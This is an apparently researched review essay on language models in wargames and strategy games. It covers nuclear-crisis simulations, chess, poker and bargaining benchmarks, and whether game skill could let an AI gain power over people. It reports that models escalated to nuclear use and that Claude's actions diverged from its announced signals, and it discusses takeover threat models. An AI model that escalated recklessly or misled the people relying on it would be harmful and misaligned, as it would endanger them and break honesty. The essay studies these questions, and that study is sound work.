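*MA-Bench* (2026) has models write military planning briefs, which a language model grades against a list of points that a good brief should contain. The briefs covered 56.9% of the points ranked critical and 37.5% of those ranked important. They rarely contained errors and lost most of their marks for omissions. In one case, a table in the source material named seven partner governments. The brief cited the table three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners", which would not tell an officer which governments to contact. Models were also much better at describing the current situation than at anticipating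 the decisions it would require. Grading against a list of points can't show whether the plan would have worked.

Models also have more basic weaknesses. Military Strategy Magazine reports that in experiments with staff officers at the Army War College, models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography, and remembering anything beyond their context window.

Any method has to distinguish three questions: whether a model escalates, whether it plays well, and whether it behaves as a human leader would. A player who threatens a nuclear strike and wins a province has escalated and, under the rules of many games, has also played well. Determining whether a president would have made the same threat requires a comparison with people.

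### Early models and 107 experts

The first well-known results came from models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models chose the actions of rival nations from a menu. All five escalated; they tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, one of the researchers, later said AI seemed to understand escalation "but not de-escalation".

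*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a two-move game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the researchers simulated the same teams with language models. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, but the differences depended on the model and how the researchers used it. A model's level of aggression changed when the researchers had it write out a discussion between the players instead of asking it directly for the team's actions.

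The simulated discussions also contained little real exchange between the players, and the simulations did not reflect players' backgrounds or personal preferences. These findings may not hold for newer models, but having people and models play the same game is still the most direct way to answer the third question.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne gave newer models a much longer game in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta has a larger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games. Twelve of them had a deadline.

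On each turn, both players go through the same steps before either sees what the other has chosen:

1. They assess the situation, their own abilities and the opponent's honesty.
2. They forecast the opponent's next action.
3. They announce what they intend to do, which Payne calls a signal.
4. They choose an action, which may differ from the signal. The 30 options run from surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear war.

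The harness keeps a record of the opponent's behavior in which older events fade, except for major betrayals. Occasionally an accident makes an action more aggressive than the player intended, and only that player knows it was an accident. The models produced about 760,000 words of reasoning according to Payne's account for general readers, or 780,000 according to the paper.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Average forecast error without a deadline |
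|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 149 points |

The wins do not include games in which a model played a copy of itself. Payne reports that models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less severe action, which an accident escalated to all-out war.

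The 95% figure may overstate actual nuclear use. Payne gives each action a number up to 1000 and counts every action numbered 450 or higher as tactical nuclear use. Action 850 is only a threat to strike strategic targets, but a player who jumped straight to it would count as having used nuclear weapons. In one game, Claude chose this threat and described it as staying below actual nuclear use.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and threats. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

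Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical use in one of six appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. With one, it did so in all eight games. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, wins would favor the deadline games at least this strongly about 3% of the time.

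However, Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. GPT-5.2 also faced Claude in three of its four games without a deadline but in only three of the eight with one. Weaker opponents can't fully explain its better results with deadlines, because it lost all three games to Claude without a deadline and won all three with one. Whatever the cause, a safety test that used only crises without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look much more restrained than it was.

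### Bluffs and forecasts

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, as were 60% at high levels. Payne considers this deliberate. According to one part of Payne's appendix, though, players see an opponent's signal only on the following turn, when they also know the action. If so, a false signal could affect the player's reputation but could not mislead anyone about the current move. That would make this a weaker test of deception than a false promise in Diplomacy.

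The forecasts were fairly accurate on average, but the averages are hard to interpret. On Payne's scale, major conventional operations count as 80 and nuclear posturing as 175, so an error of average size could mean expecting conventional operations and facing nuclear posturing. Near the top of the scale, the same error is smaller than the gap between a strategic threat (850) and a final warning (950). Comparing the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action, would help.

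Models made their worst forecasts near deadlines. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat instead and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in two other games, relying on GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before a massive strike. As in Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, the models had the relevant information but used it poorly.

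### What causes the escalation?

Payne's rules reward aggression. After each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. In the 12-turn game, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points, so GPT-5.2 had to gain about nine points in at most two turns, and it did so with a threat. A player who makes concessions while the other attacks loses territory, and the victory conditions do not reward peace. The absence of concessions is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it first appears.

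Ricci withdrew an earlier claim that deterrence had failed in *Age of LLM*, similarly concluding that the result was largely a product of the game's rules. No losing model launched a nuclear weapon early as a precaution, even when it had a working silo.

The rules only partly explain the models' behavior, because different models behaved very differently under the same rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and posturing, while a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended by turn 7. These games used different scenarios, but Payne saw similar contrasts between models in the same scenario.

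Panda and Reddie attribute models' tendency to escalate to the text they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This could plausibly explain why models escalate in general, but not why GPT-5.2 and Claude differ, since both were presumably trained on the same classics.

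Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings of its answers, and that a deadline can override it. Panda and Reddie say Payne blames this training for escalation, which is nearly the reverse of what Payne suggests. Outsiders can't test Payne's suggestion without knowing more about how OpenAI trained the model.

Prompts matter too. Payne's brief for Beta's leader describes an unpredictable person who in effect decides by "intuition with bravado", and Gemini described itself in almost the same words when it played Beta. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but part of that personality was written into the brief. Payne responds that each model played both countries and kept its own style.

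Small changes in wording can affect whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the final decision in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons. Several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine answered when the prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The study then changed only the language of the prompt, and its full title implies that models were less likely to recommend a strike when prompted in Japanese. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes to an earlier study's wargame substantially reduced escalation.

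### League and Dawson's test

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected escalation when they put language models in charge of two nuclear powers with a long border dispute. In the first version of their game, the models set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one country, Red, also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

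They ran each version only a few times, so the pattern could be luck. It nevertheless suggests that a stated goal can matter more than extra weapons. Their game differed from Payne's in another way, because players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The two differences give four possible designs:

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players describe their moves freely | League and Dawson's first two versions | League and Dawson's third version |
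| Players choose from a menu | Neither study | Closest to Payne's games |

Payne's games only roughly fit the last cell. Payne did not state an ultimate objective, but the harness made one side the aggressor, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

League and Dawson propose running all four designs a few hundred times in total, using the same model version and scenario throughout. If nuclear use were common only in the right-hand column, the likely cause would be the stated goal. If it were common only in the bottom row, the likely cause would be the menu. Similar rates in all four designs would suggest that the cause was the model, its training or the scenario. With 100 games per design, a difference between 40% and 60% would be almost three standard errors, so the proposed runs are enough to detect a large effect.

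The explanations may also work together. A model might learn from training texts that states get what they want through threats, while a stated goal gives it a reason to make them. In that case, the test would show that goals matter but would not rule out the training data as a cause. League and Dawson also want to repeat their studies with several models, because a result from one may not apply to the rest. They argue that if the game's structure is responsible, earlier studies measured the harness more than the models.

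### Can models stand in for people?

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons in this game. A comparison with real leaders is biased against the models, because wargames encourage players to act. A fair test would give people the same rules, deadlines and choice of actions.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace professional players in matrix games, where players propose actions in their own words and argue about what would happen. People come to a game with grudges against the facilitator and preferences among the other players. They also forget things, in a pattern nobody knows well enough to reproduce. A model draws on far more information than even a well-informed expert, which Cohen considers a disadvantage because real leaders don't know everything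 either.

Payne's harness imitated forgetting by letting old events fade, but this only crudely approximates how a tired official misremembers a briefing. Lamparth and colleagues could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds, which also supports Cohen's argument, though their evidence comes from early models.

Panda and Reddie similarly call it a "category error" to treat games played only by models as wargames. They think researchers can learn about models from such games, but little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis.

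League and Dawson agree that researchers learn more about models than about people from games among models, but they expect leaders to rely increasingly on AI advice, which makes the models' behavior worth studying for its own sake. They add that human players are hard to control for and expensive to bring together. Models can play hundreds of games in hours, and researchers can change one condition at a time. But repeating a game with one model doesn't remove its biases, so researchers also need other models and an outside standard. Matlin and colleagues, who reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames, note that military organizations have begun using language models to explore the consequences of real decisions.

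A model may be useful as an opponent even if it imitates a particular leader poorly. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game in which people from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russia in the Arctic. Before each decision, the AI had to weigh Russian priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and limits on escalation. The institute concludes that the AI kept up effective pressure on the human players. A challenging opponent may be enough for training people to make decisions under pressure, though this result does not show that Russia would act the same way.

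Panda and Reddie would mostly use models to support human players, by writing scenarios, suggesting how an adversary might respond, and looking for patterns in the transcripts. War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, describes seminars that used models to speed up adjudication, the job of deciding what happens after each move. Bias could be harder to notice in an adjudicator than in a player, because an adjudicator that makes threats succeed too often would teach people to make more of them. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 2021 study, from before language models were common in wargames, which found that computer assistance can make play more rational and also lead to more nuclear use.

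## Has strategic skill grown as fast as mathematics and programming?

Crisis simulations rarely produce a score, so they can't show whether models are getting better at strategy. Games with a clear winner can, if their scores are comparable from year to year. Many published scores aren't, because they come from arenas where models play only each other.

### How an arena combines several games

Game Arena runs chess, poker and Werewolf with the same kind of harness. In the results Google DeepMind published in September 2026, each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of poker.

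To reduce the effect of luck in poker, the harness dealt each series of 100 hands twice, with the models swapping seats and cards, so both got the same good and bad hands. It also revealed both players' cards after every hand, which gave the models more chance to learn each other's habits. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, the most of the ten models, and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9.

Game Arena scores each game in its own unit and has no combined rating yet. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) offers a way to create one. It reduces every result to which of two models did better, then fits one set of ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo. Each game gets equal weight, however many matches it contributes. Suppose model A wins 900 of 1,000 chess games against model B, but only 40 of 100 poker matches. A leads by 308 rating points (an 85% win rate) if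 all matches count equally, but by 108 points (65%) if the two games count equally.

Lanctot, who also worked on Game Arena, replaces the fixed number of matches per pair with a schedule that gives more matches to closely matched pairs. In Game Arena's chess results, Gemini 3 Pro is 1,325 points ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 and should score more than 99.9% against it, so most of their 40 games add nothing. Gemini 3 Pro is only 28 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, and distinguishing that lead from an even match would take about 600 games. In a test with ten games, the new schedule cut the number of matches by about 62%.

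In GameBench 2, run by the DuelLab project, models write programs that play board games against each other, and don't choose the moves themselves. DuelLab's *About this benchmark* explains that the games stay private during evaluation to prevent memorization. DuelLab rates the programs in each game, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, and averages across games. Running more matches is easy, but it doesn't remove the luck involved in writing a program. In July 2026, the top entrant, Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort, had played 1,245 matches with only eight programs, one for each game. It scored 100 in its best game and 0 in its worst, and a single bug could have caused the 0.

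A model's win rate can rise without its strategy improving. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separates skill in completed games from reliability, meaning that a model avoids timeouts and repeated invalid moves. It uses about 38,000 matches from *TextArena* (2025), an academic arena with more than 57 text games and leaderboards that include people. A model that breaks down in 30% of its games and wins 60% of the rest wins 42% overall, and could raise that to 60% just by learning to follow the format.

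### Ratings that move when the model does not

Game Arena's chess scale sets the lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0. If that model were removed, the next lowest, Claude Haiku 4.5, would fall from 122 to 0, and every other model would also lose 122 points without playing any differently. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gave o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 in August 2025, while the September 2026 report gives it 1009. These ratings can't show whether o3 got worse, because the first is on a human scale and the second is its lead over DeepSeek V3.2.

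Adding similar players can also change a ranking. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* shows that Elo-based systems are sensitive to redundant data. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so that all three have the same rating. If three copies of C join, B gets more easy opponents and A more hard ones, so B's rating rises above A's even though A still usually beats B.

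Opponents with fixed ratings solve both problems. ChessBenchLLM, the public chess list described earlier, never changes the ratings of its random player, its two versions of Maia, or Eubos, a search program rated 2357. Models' scores against these opponents therefore stay comparable as other models join. But the fixed opponents have to cover the models' whole range of strength. Eubos has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, so the best models are still below the top of the scale. The lower end is less reliable, because the random player's rating is assigned rather than measured.

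### Chess ratings by release date

These are some of the best ratings on the list by release date:

| Released | Model | Rating | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | $0.04 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 148 | $1.63 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1334 | $1.63 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | 1963 | $2.19 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | 2178 | $3.95 |
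| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 2243 | $0.35 |

The 2023 model, which continues game records instead of answering a user, held the highest rating for 26 months. Among the other models, the best rating rose by about 1,800 points in the 11 months to November 2025, and then by 280 points in the following year. The 280-point gain is uncertain by about 250 points either way, and the 65 points gained since February 2026 could easily be due to chance.

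The price of good play fell much faster in 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon seems to play about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro for an eleventh of the cost. A year earlier, the best reasoning model at a similar price was Grok 4.1 Fast, rated 1445. The best rating at about 35 cents a game therefore rose roughly 800 points in a year, nearly three times the gain with no limit on price.

Reasoning effort complicates such comparisons. ChessBenchLLM rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 345 and Gemini 3 Pro at 1963, which confirms the gain Kelly reported from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. But at medium effort, Gemini 3 Pro is rated only 623.

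General capability can also rise while chess gets worse. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index on which the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table compares that index with the chess ratings of OpenAI's models at high effort:

| Model | Released | General capability index | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 1430 |
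| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 1072 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 1148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 378 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 1587 |

The fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance. The list's prompt may not suit some of these models well, since GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in Bhaskar and colleagues' test. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reached 1996, so the decline was temporary. The decline still counts against a simple version of the capability view, in which general progress reliably brings better strategy.

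The same models kept improving at writing programs that play games. On GameBench 2 in July 2026, at the highest effort, GPT-5 scored 44.4, GPT-5.4 66.7, GPT-5.5 67.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.4. These scores are comparable because all the programs were in the same pool at the same time. However, the order of the last three depends on the scoring method, since GPT-5.4 had the highest unadjusted Elo rating.

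### A long game and a social one

Among long games, Earthborne Rangers has the clearest repeated measurements. In July 2026, leading models did not improve with practice, but by October they did, and they beat the median person on average. Results on NetHack improved even more. The best model made about 1.5% progress in late 2024, and GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026, though the two results used different harnesses.

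Werewolf has no comparable series, because its January and September 2026 results cover the same generation of models. Bargaining is a better social test of growth, because *TERMS-Bench* tested models from different years against the same simulated counterpart. GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, took 19% of the surplus, while five leading models from early 2026 took 53% to 69%. But the newer models showed no consistent trend, since Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor.

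Poker against GTO Wizard AI shows a similar pattern, with a large improvement since GPT-4 but no clear difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5.

### Percentages, ratings and hours

Models improved very quickly at mathematics. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, that October. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026. In OpenAI figures quoted by the software company Vellum, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5, from June.

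The test changed during this period. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised version with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. The revision probably explains little of the rise. The revised version has five fewer problems, and even if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all five, its 18 correct answers would be only 42% of the new set, though corrections to other problems could also have mattered.

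METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures programming skill by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR estimated that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase per year. They rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, though the newer figure comes from harder tasks.

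These measures have no common unit. A percentage can't exceed 100, and the same gain in ability can raise it a lot or a little, depending on how many problems were only slightly too hard for the model. A chess rating has no ceiling and no natural zero, whereas a duration has a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one duration is twice another.

Converting scores to odds does not make progress in chess and mathematics comparable. A gain of 120 Elo points doubles a player's odds of winning against the same opponent, so the odds implied by the best chess rating doubled about 2.3 times in the year to November 2026. METR's horizon would double 3.3 times in a year. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the odds of a correct answer went from 7 to 1 against the model to about 40 to 1 in its favor, or eight doublings in 11 months. This does not mean that mathematics improved more than three times as fast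 as chess, because if most Tier 4 problems are about equally difficult, a modest gain in ability could take a model from solving few of them to solving nearly all.

Ranking models avoids the problem of comparing scores in different units, but rankings don't measure how fast skills improve. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six video games, with optional aids for perception, memory and reasoning. Across eight models, the game rankings were highly correlated with rankings in mathematics and programming, but all of the models could still be improving much faster at mathematics than at games.

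### From novice to expert

The time it takes to get from one human level to another can be compared across fields, if only roughly:

| Field | Earlier result | Latest result | Professional level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | About 5% of Tier 4, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | Yes, on these problems |
| Programming | One-hour tasks, March 2025 | Tasks of up to 27 hours, November 2026 | Yes, on many tasks with checkable answers |
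| Chess, reasoning models | Below the random player, December 2024 | Strong amateur, November 2026 | No |
| Poker | Worse than always folding, GPT-4 | Near GTO Wizard AI's 2018 rival Slumbot, GPT-5.5 | Unknown |
| Bargaining | 19% of the surplus, GPT-4o-mini | 69%, Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown |

Mathematics took 14 months, but models started above novice level, since they could already solve many easier problems in July 2025. In chess, reasoning models started out weaker than a player that moves at random and became strong amateurs in 23 months. Chess progress was therefore also fast, measured by the range of human ability covered. But models have reached professional level on important tests in mathematics and programming, while general-purpose models still play chess well below grandmaster level. Nobody has published the matches against professionals that would settle the question for poker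 and bargaining.

### Do laboratories rank alike across games?

Eight models have results in all three Game Arena games. Their ranks among the eight are:

| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
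| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and close to zero between chess and poker. With only eight models, even 0.62 could be due to chance. Google's models lead in two games but come fifth and sixth in poker, so no laboratory leads in all three.

Models from the same laboratory tend to have similar strengths. The two Gemini models rank next to each other in all three games, and so do the two Claude models. Random rankings would put both pairs together in about one game out of 14. This is suggestive, but such patterns are easier to find after seeing the results, and the two Grok models are far apart in poker. Gemini 3 Pro did poorly in poker partly because it played cautiously. It folded 44% of the time when its opponent opened the betting, whereas GPT-5.2 folded less than 8% of the time.

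MOVE 37 found even more variety, with nine models coming first in at least one of its 17 games. But its 23 models played only 407 matches, about 24 per game, so many of those first places could be due to luck.

### Why growth is uneven

Easily checked rewards can't explain why general-purpose models are further behind in chess than in mathematics. Companies can easily reward a model in training when a program can check its answer, and this applies to chess as much as to mathematics and programming. A program can determine who won, and Stockfish can grade every move. QUEEN and LoGos show that training with these rewards works.

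A lack of strong opponents can't explain the gap in chess or poker either, since both games have superhuman programs to practice against. It is a better explanation for Diplomacy and Werewolf, where few programs can both talk and play well. In those games, an agent that practices against copies of itself may also learn conventions that fail with other players.

Cost matters more for long games. At public prices, 10,000 chess games by Gemini 4 Carbon would cost about $3,500. At the reported $31 to $229 per game, 10,000 games of Civilization VI would cost between $310,000 and $2.3 million. Companies pay less to run their own models, but the difference would still be large. Yet models improved quickly in 2026 at NetHack and Earthborne Rangers, which are also long. Keeping notes, using tools and recovering from mistakes help in both these games and long software tasks, so some of the progress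 may have carried over from training for software work.

The choice of training tasks is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train models to program and few to train them to play chess. This would explain why the chess ratings of OpenAI's models fell while the models improved at other tasks, and why models from the same laboratory have similar strengths. In February, LLM Skirmish (2026), an arena where models write programs for a real-time strategy game, pointed out that models could complete whole programming projects in one attempt but struggled to get out of a cave in Pokémon Red. That contrast also fits this explanation.

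The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because companies rarely disclose which games, if any, they train on. Google's lead in chess could come from game-specific training, from more chess in the text its models learned from, or from a way of reasoning that suits the game. Testing successive versions of a model on newly invented games would help distinguish these causes, since neither special training nor memorized chess games would give it much advantage there.

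## Does winning at games carry over to power in the world?

GPT-6 Astra has won a game of NetHack and plays chess like a strong amateur, but neither skill gives it money, votes or an army. Writers on AI risk have long asked whether the abilities behind such wins could give an AI that kind of power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might develop. One is strategizing, which the computer scientists Barak and Edelman describe in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* as the ability to make long-term plans to achieve distant goals. The others are improving AI systems, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom worries that an AI far ahead of people in such abilities could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

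### Why general-purpose models are different

Stockfish's victories pose no threat because it can only play chess. A general-purpose model uses the same abilities in games as in other work, so one that haggles well in a simulation can also haggle over real goods. Claude agents traded real goods in Anthropic's employee market, and the stronger model got better prices. This is direct evidence that such skills carry over, though only for small sums.

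Models' rankings in chess and poker are almost unrelated, which is a reason to doubt that skill at games carries over to politics. But rankings only compare models with one another, so every model could still be getting better at both games and at politics.

An AI that was exceptionally good at hacking or technology research could become powerful even with mediocre strategy, so weak play in Civilization is only limited reassurance.

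### Does planning further ahead pay less?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, and that an AI with long-term goals may one day exist. They doubt it would have a large advantage, because its opponents would be people with AI tools of their own. These tools would have short-term goals, meaning they produce things people can judge on their merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy this way until the company has carried it out.

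Barak and Edelman's main argument is that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple rule does, but neither does much better than the seasonal average for a date months away. They think companies and countries are similarly unpredictable, so elaborate plans of moves and countermoves would soon lose their value.

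Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range of test scores. On Swedish army entrance tests, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored about 1.2 above it and earned a third as much as the executives. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies also choose leaders for their experience and contacts, and we can infer little from differences among humans about a mind far outside the human range.

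The weather comparison also leaves out course correction. A sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next month's wind by correcting course every day. Similarly, a strategist who makes slightly better corrections than rivals could gain a large lead without seeing any further ahead. An advantage of 1% a week, if it compounds, grows to 68% after a year. Barak and Edelman could answer that each correction is a short-term judgment that people with good AI tools could make equally well.

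The disagreement then depends on whether people would still contribute anything. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, presumably because the person would now add nothing. They expect people to remain useful in real-world strategy because it is less predictable than chess.

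In the comments, one reader argued that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every long-term strategy fails. Another denied that scientists have only short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies plan only for the next quarter.

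Part of the essay is also out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote it in the time of GPT-3, and said that training by reward had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used such training to greatly improve models' reasoning. But game results can't refute the main argument, because Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game as a short-term goal. By their definition, even a full game of NetHack is short-term, since its result is clear at the end and the player can start again.

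### How much room is there above people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people and organizations stay in control. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess", distinguishing three kinds of limit on what people can do. In chess the limit is computation, so whoever calculates faster wins. In writing the limit is intrinsic, meaning the best human work may already be close to as good as writing can be. In medical research the limit is knowledge, which must come from experiments that take time however clever the researcher is.

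Games differ in how far a program can surpass the best people. No one can compete with a chess program running on an ordinary laptop. Programs can also far outplay people in games with hidden information, such as Stratego, where Ataraxos easily beat a world champion. But in Slay the Spire, a program with millions of games of practice wins only about as often as the best people, perhaps because some runs are impossible to win.

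Forecasting is a better test because real-world strategists depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. It also suggests that their argument may prove wrong, as similar claims about chess did.

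According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in the latest Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with about fifty questions, and an AI came third. The post predicts that the best AI will match the best people within about six months. A tie would not show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, because it would also happen if AI could only ever become slightly better than people. They would be wrong if the best AI kept improving until it was far ahead of teams of expert forecasters, and probably right if it stopped improving soon after catching up.

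### What games supply and the world does not

A typical game has fixed rules, a known goal, unlimited practice and quick feedback. Some games in earlier sections lack one of these, so they give a rough idea of how much each matters.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without stated rules or goals, but Astra solved nearly all of them when the harness preserved its reasoning. Models can therefore discover rules they weren't told. However, the rules of those games don't change, whereas in the world a losing side can pass a law, call in an ally or cut off its rival's electricity.

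ARC-AGI-3 has a definite goal, though the player has to discover it. When League and Dawson let models choose their own goals in a nuclear crisis, the models avoided war, but nobody could say whether they had played well. A leader has to decide what counts as success, and games offer little evidence of how well models do that.

The newest models learn from the ten practice playthroughs that Earthborne Rangers allows, but they can replay the same opening segment. Barak and Edelman stress that a chess program in training can return to a position and try another move, which nobody can do after a failed merger or a lost war.

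Slow feedback seems to cause the most trouble. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about one attempt in three gets through 10 actions and can earn a reward, but only one in 38,000 gets through 100. Barak and Edelman infer that training by reward gets exponentially harder as the horizon grows. Researchers often address this by rewarding intermediate steps. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy with a point for each supply center gained, a point off for each one lost, and a small bonus for sending messages. The model improved in only one of the two training runs they analyzed. Supply centers are a good measure of progress because the rules use them to decide who wins. Outside games, a planner that pursues a convenient measure, such as quarterly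 sales, may damage its long-term position. The Civilization agents that missed their rivals' progress had a similar problem, since their own scores looked healthy.

Players also usually start a game roughly even. In the world, governments and large companies already have most of the money, weapons and legal authority. An AI would have to overcome that advantage or persuade them to share these resources.

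### Training on games and testing on other things

If games teach general strategic skill, training a model on games should also improve its performance on other tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. The models learned only from who won. Because some seats have an advantage, the method subtracts the average result for each game and seat from the player's score. If the first player averages +0.3, for example, a win in that seat counts as 0.7 instead of 1, and a loss as −1.3 instead of −1. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning.

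The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5%, while training it to imitate 25,000 games by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%. Practice against a fixed opponent also helped less than self-play, although the model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%.

Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, trained only to predict text, so almost any practice at reasoning before answering might raise its scores. Models already trained to answer questions gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 1.4.

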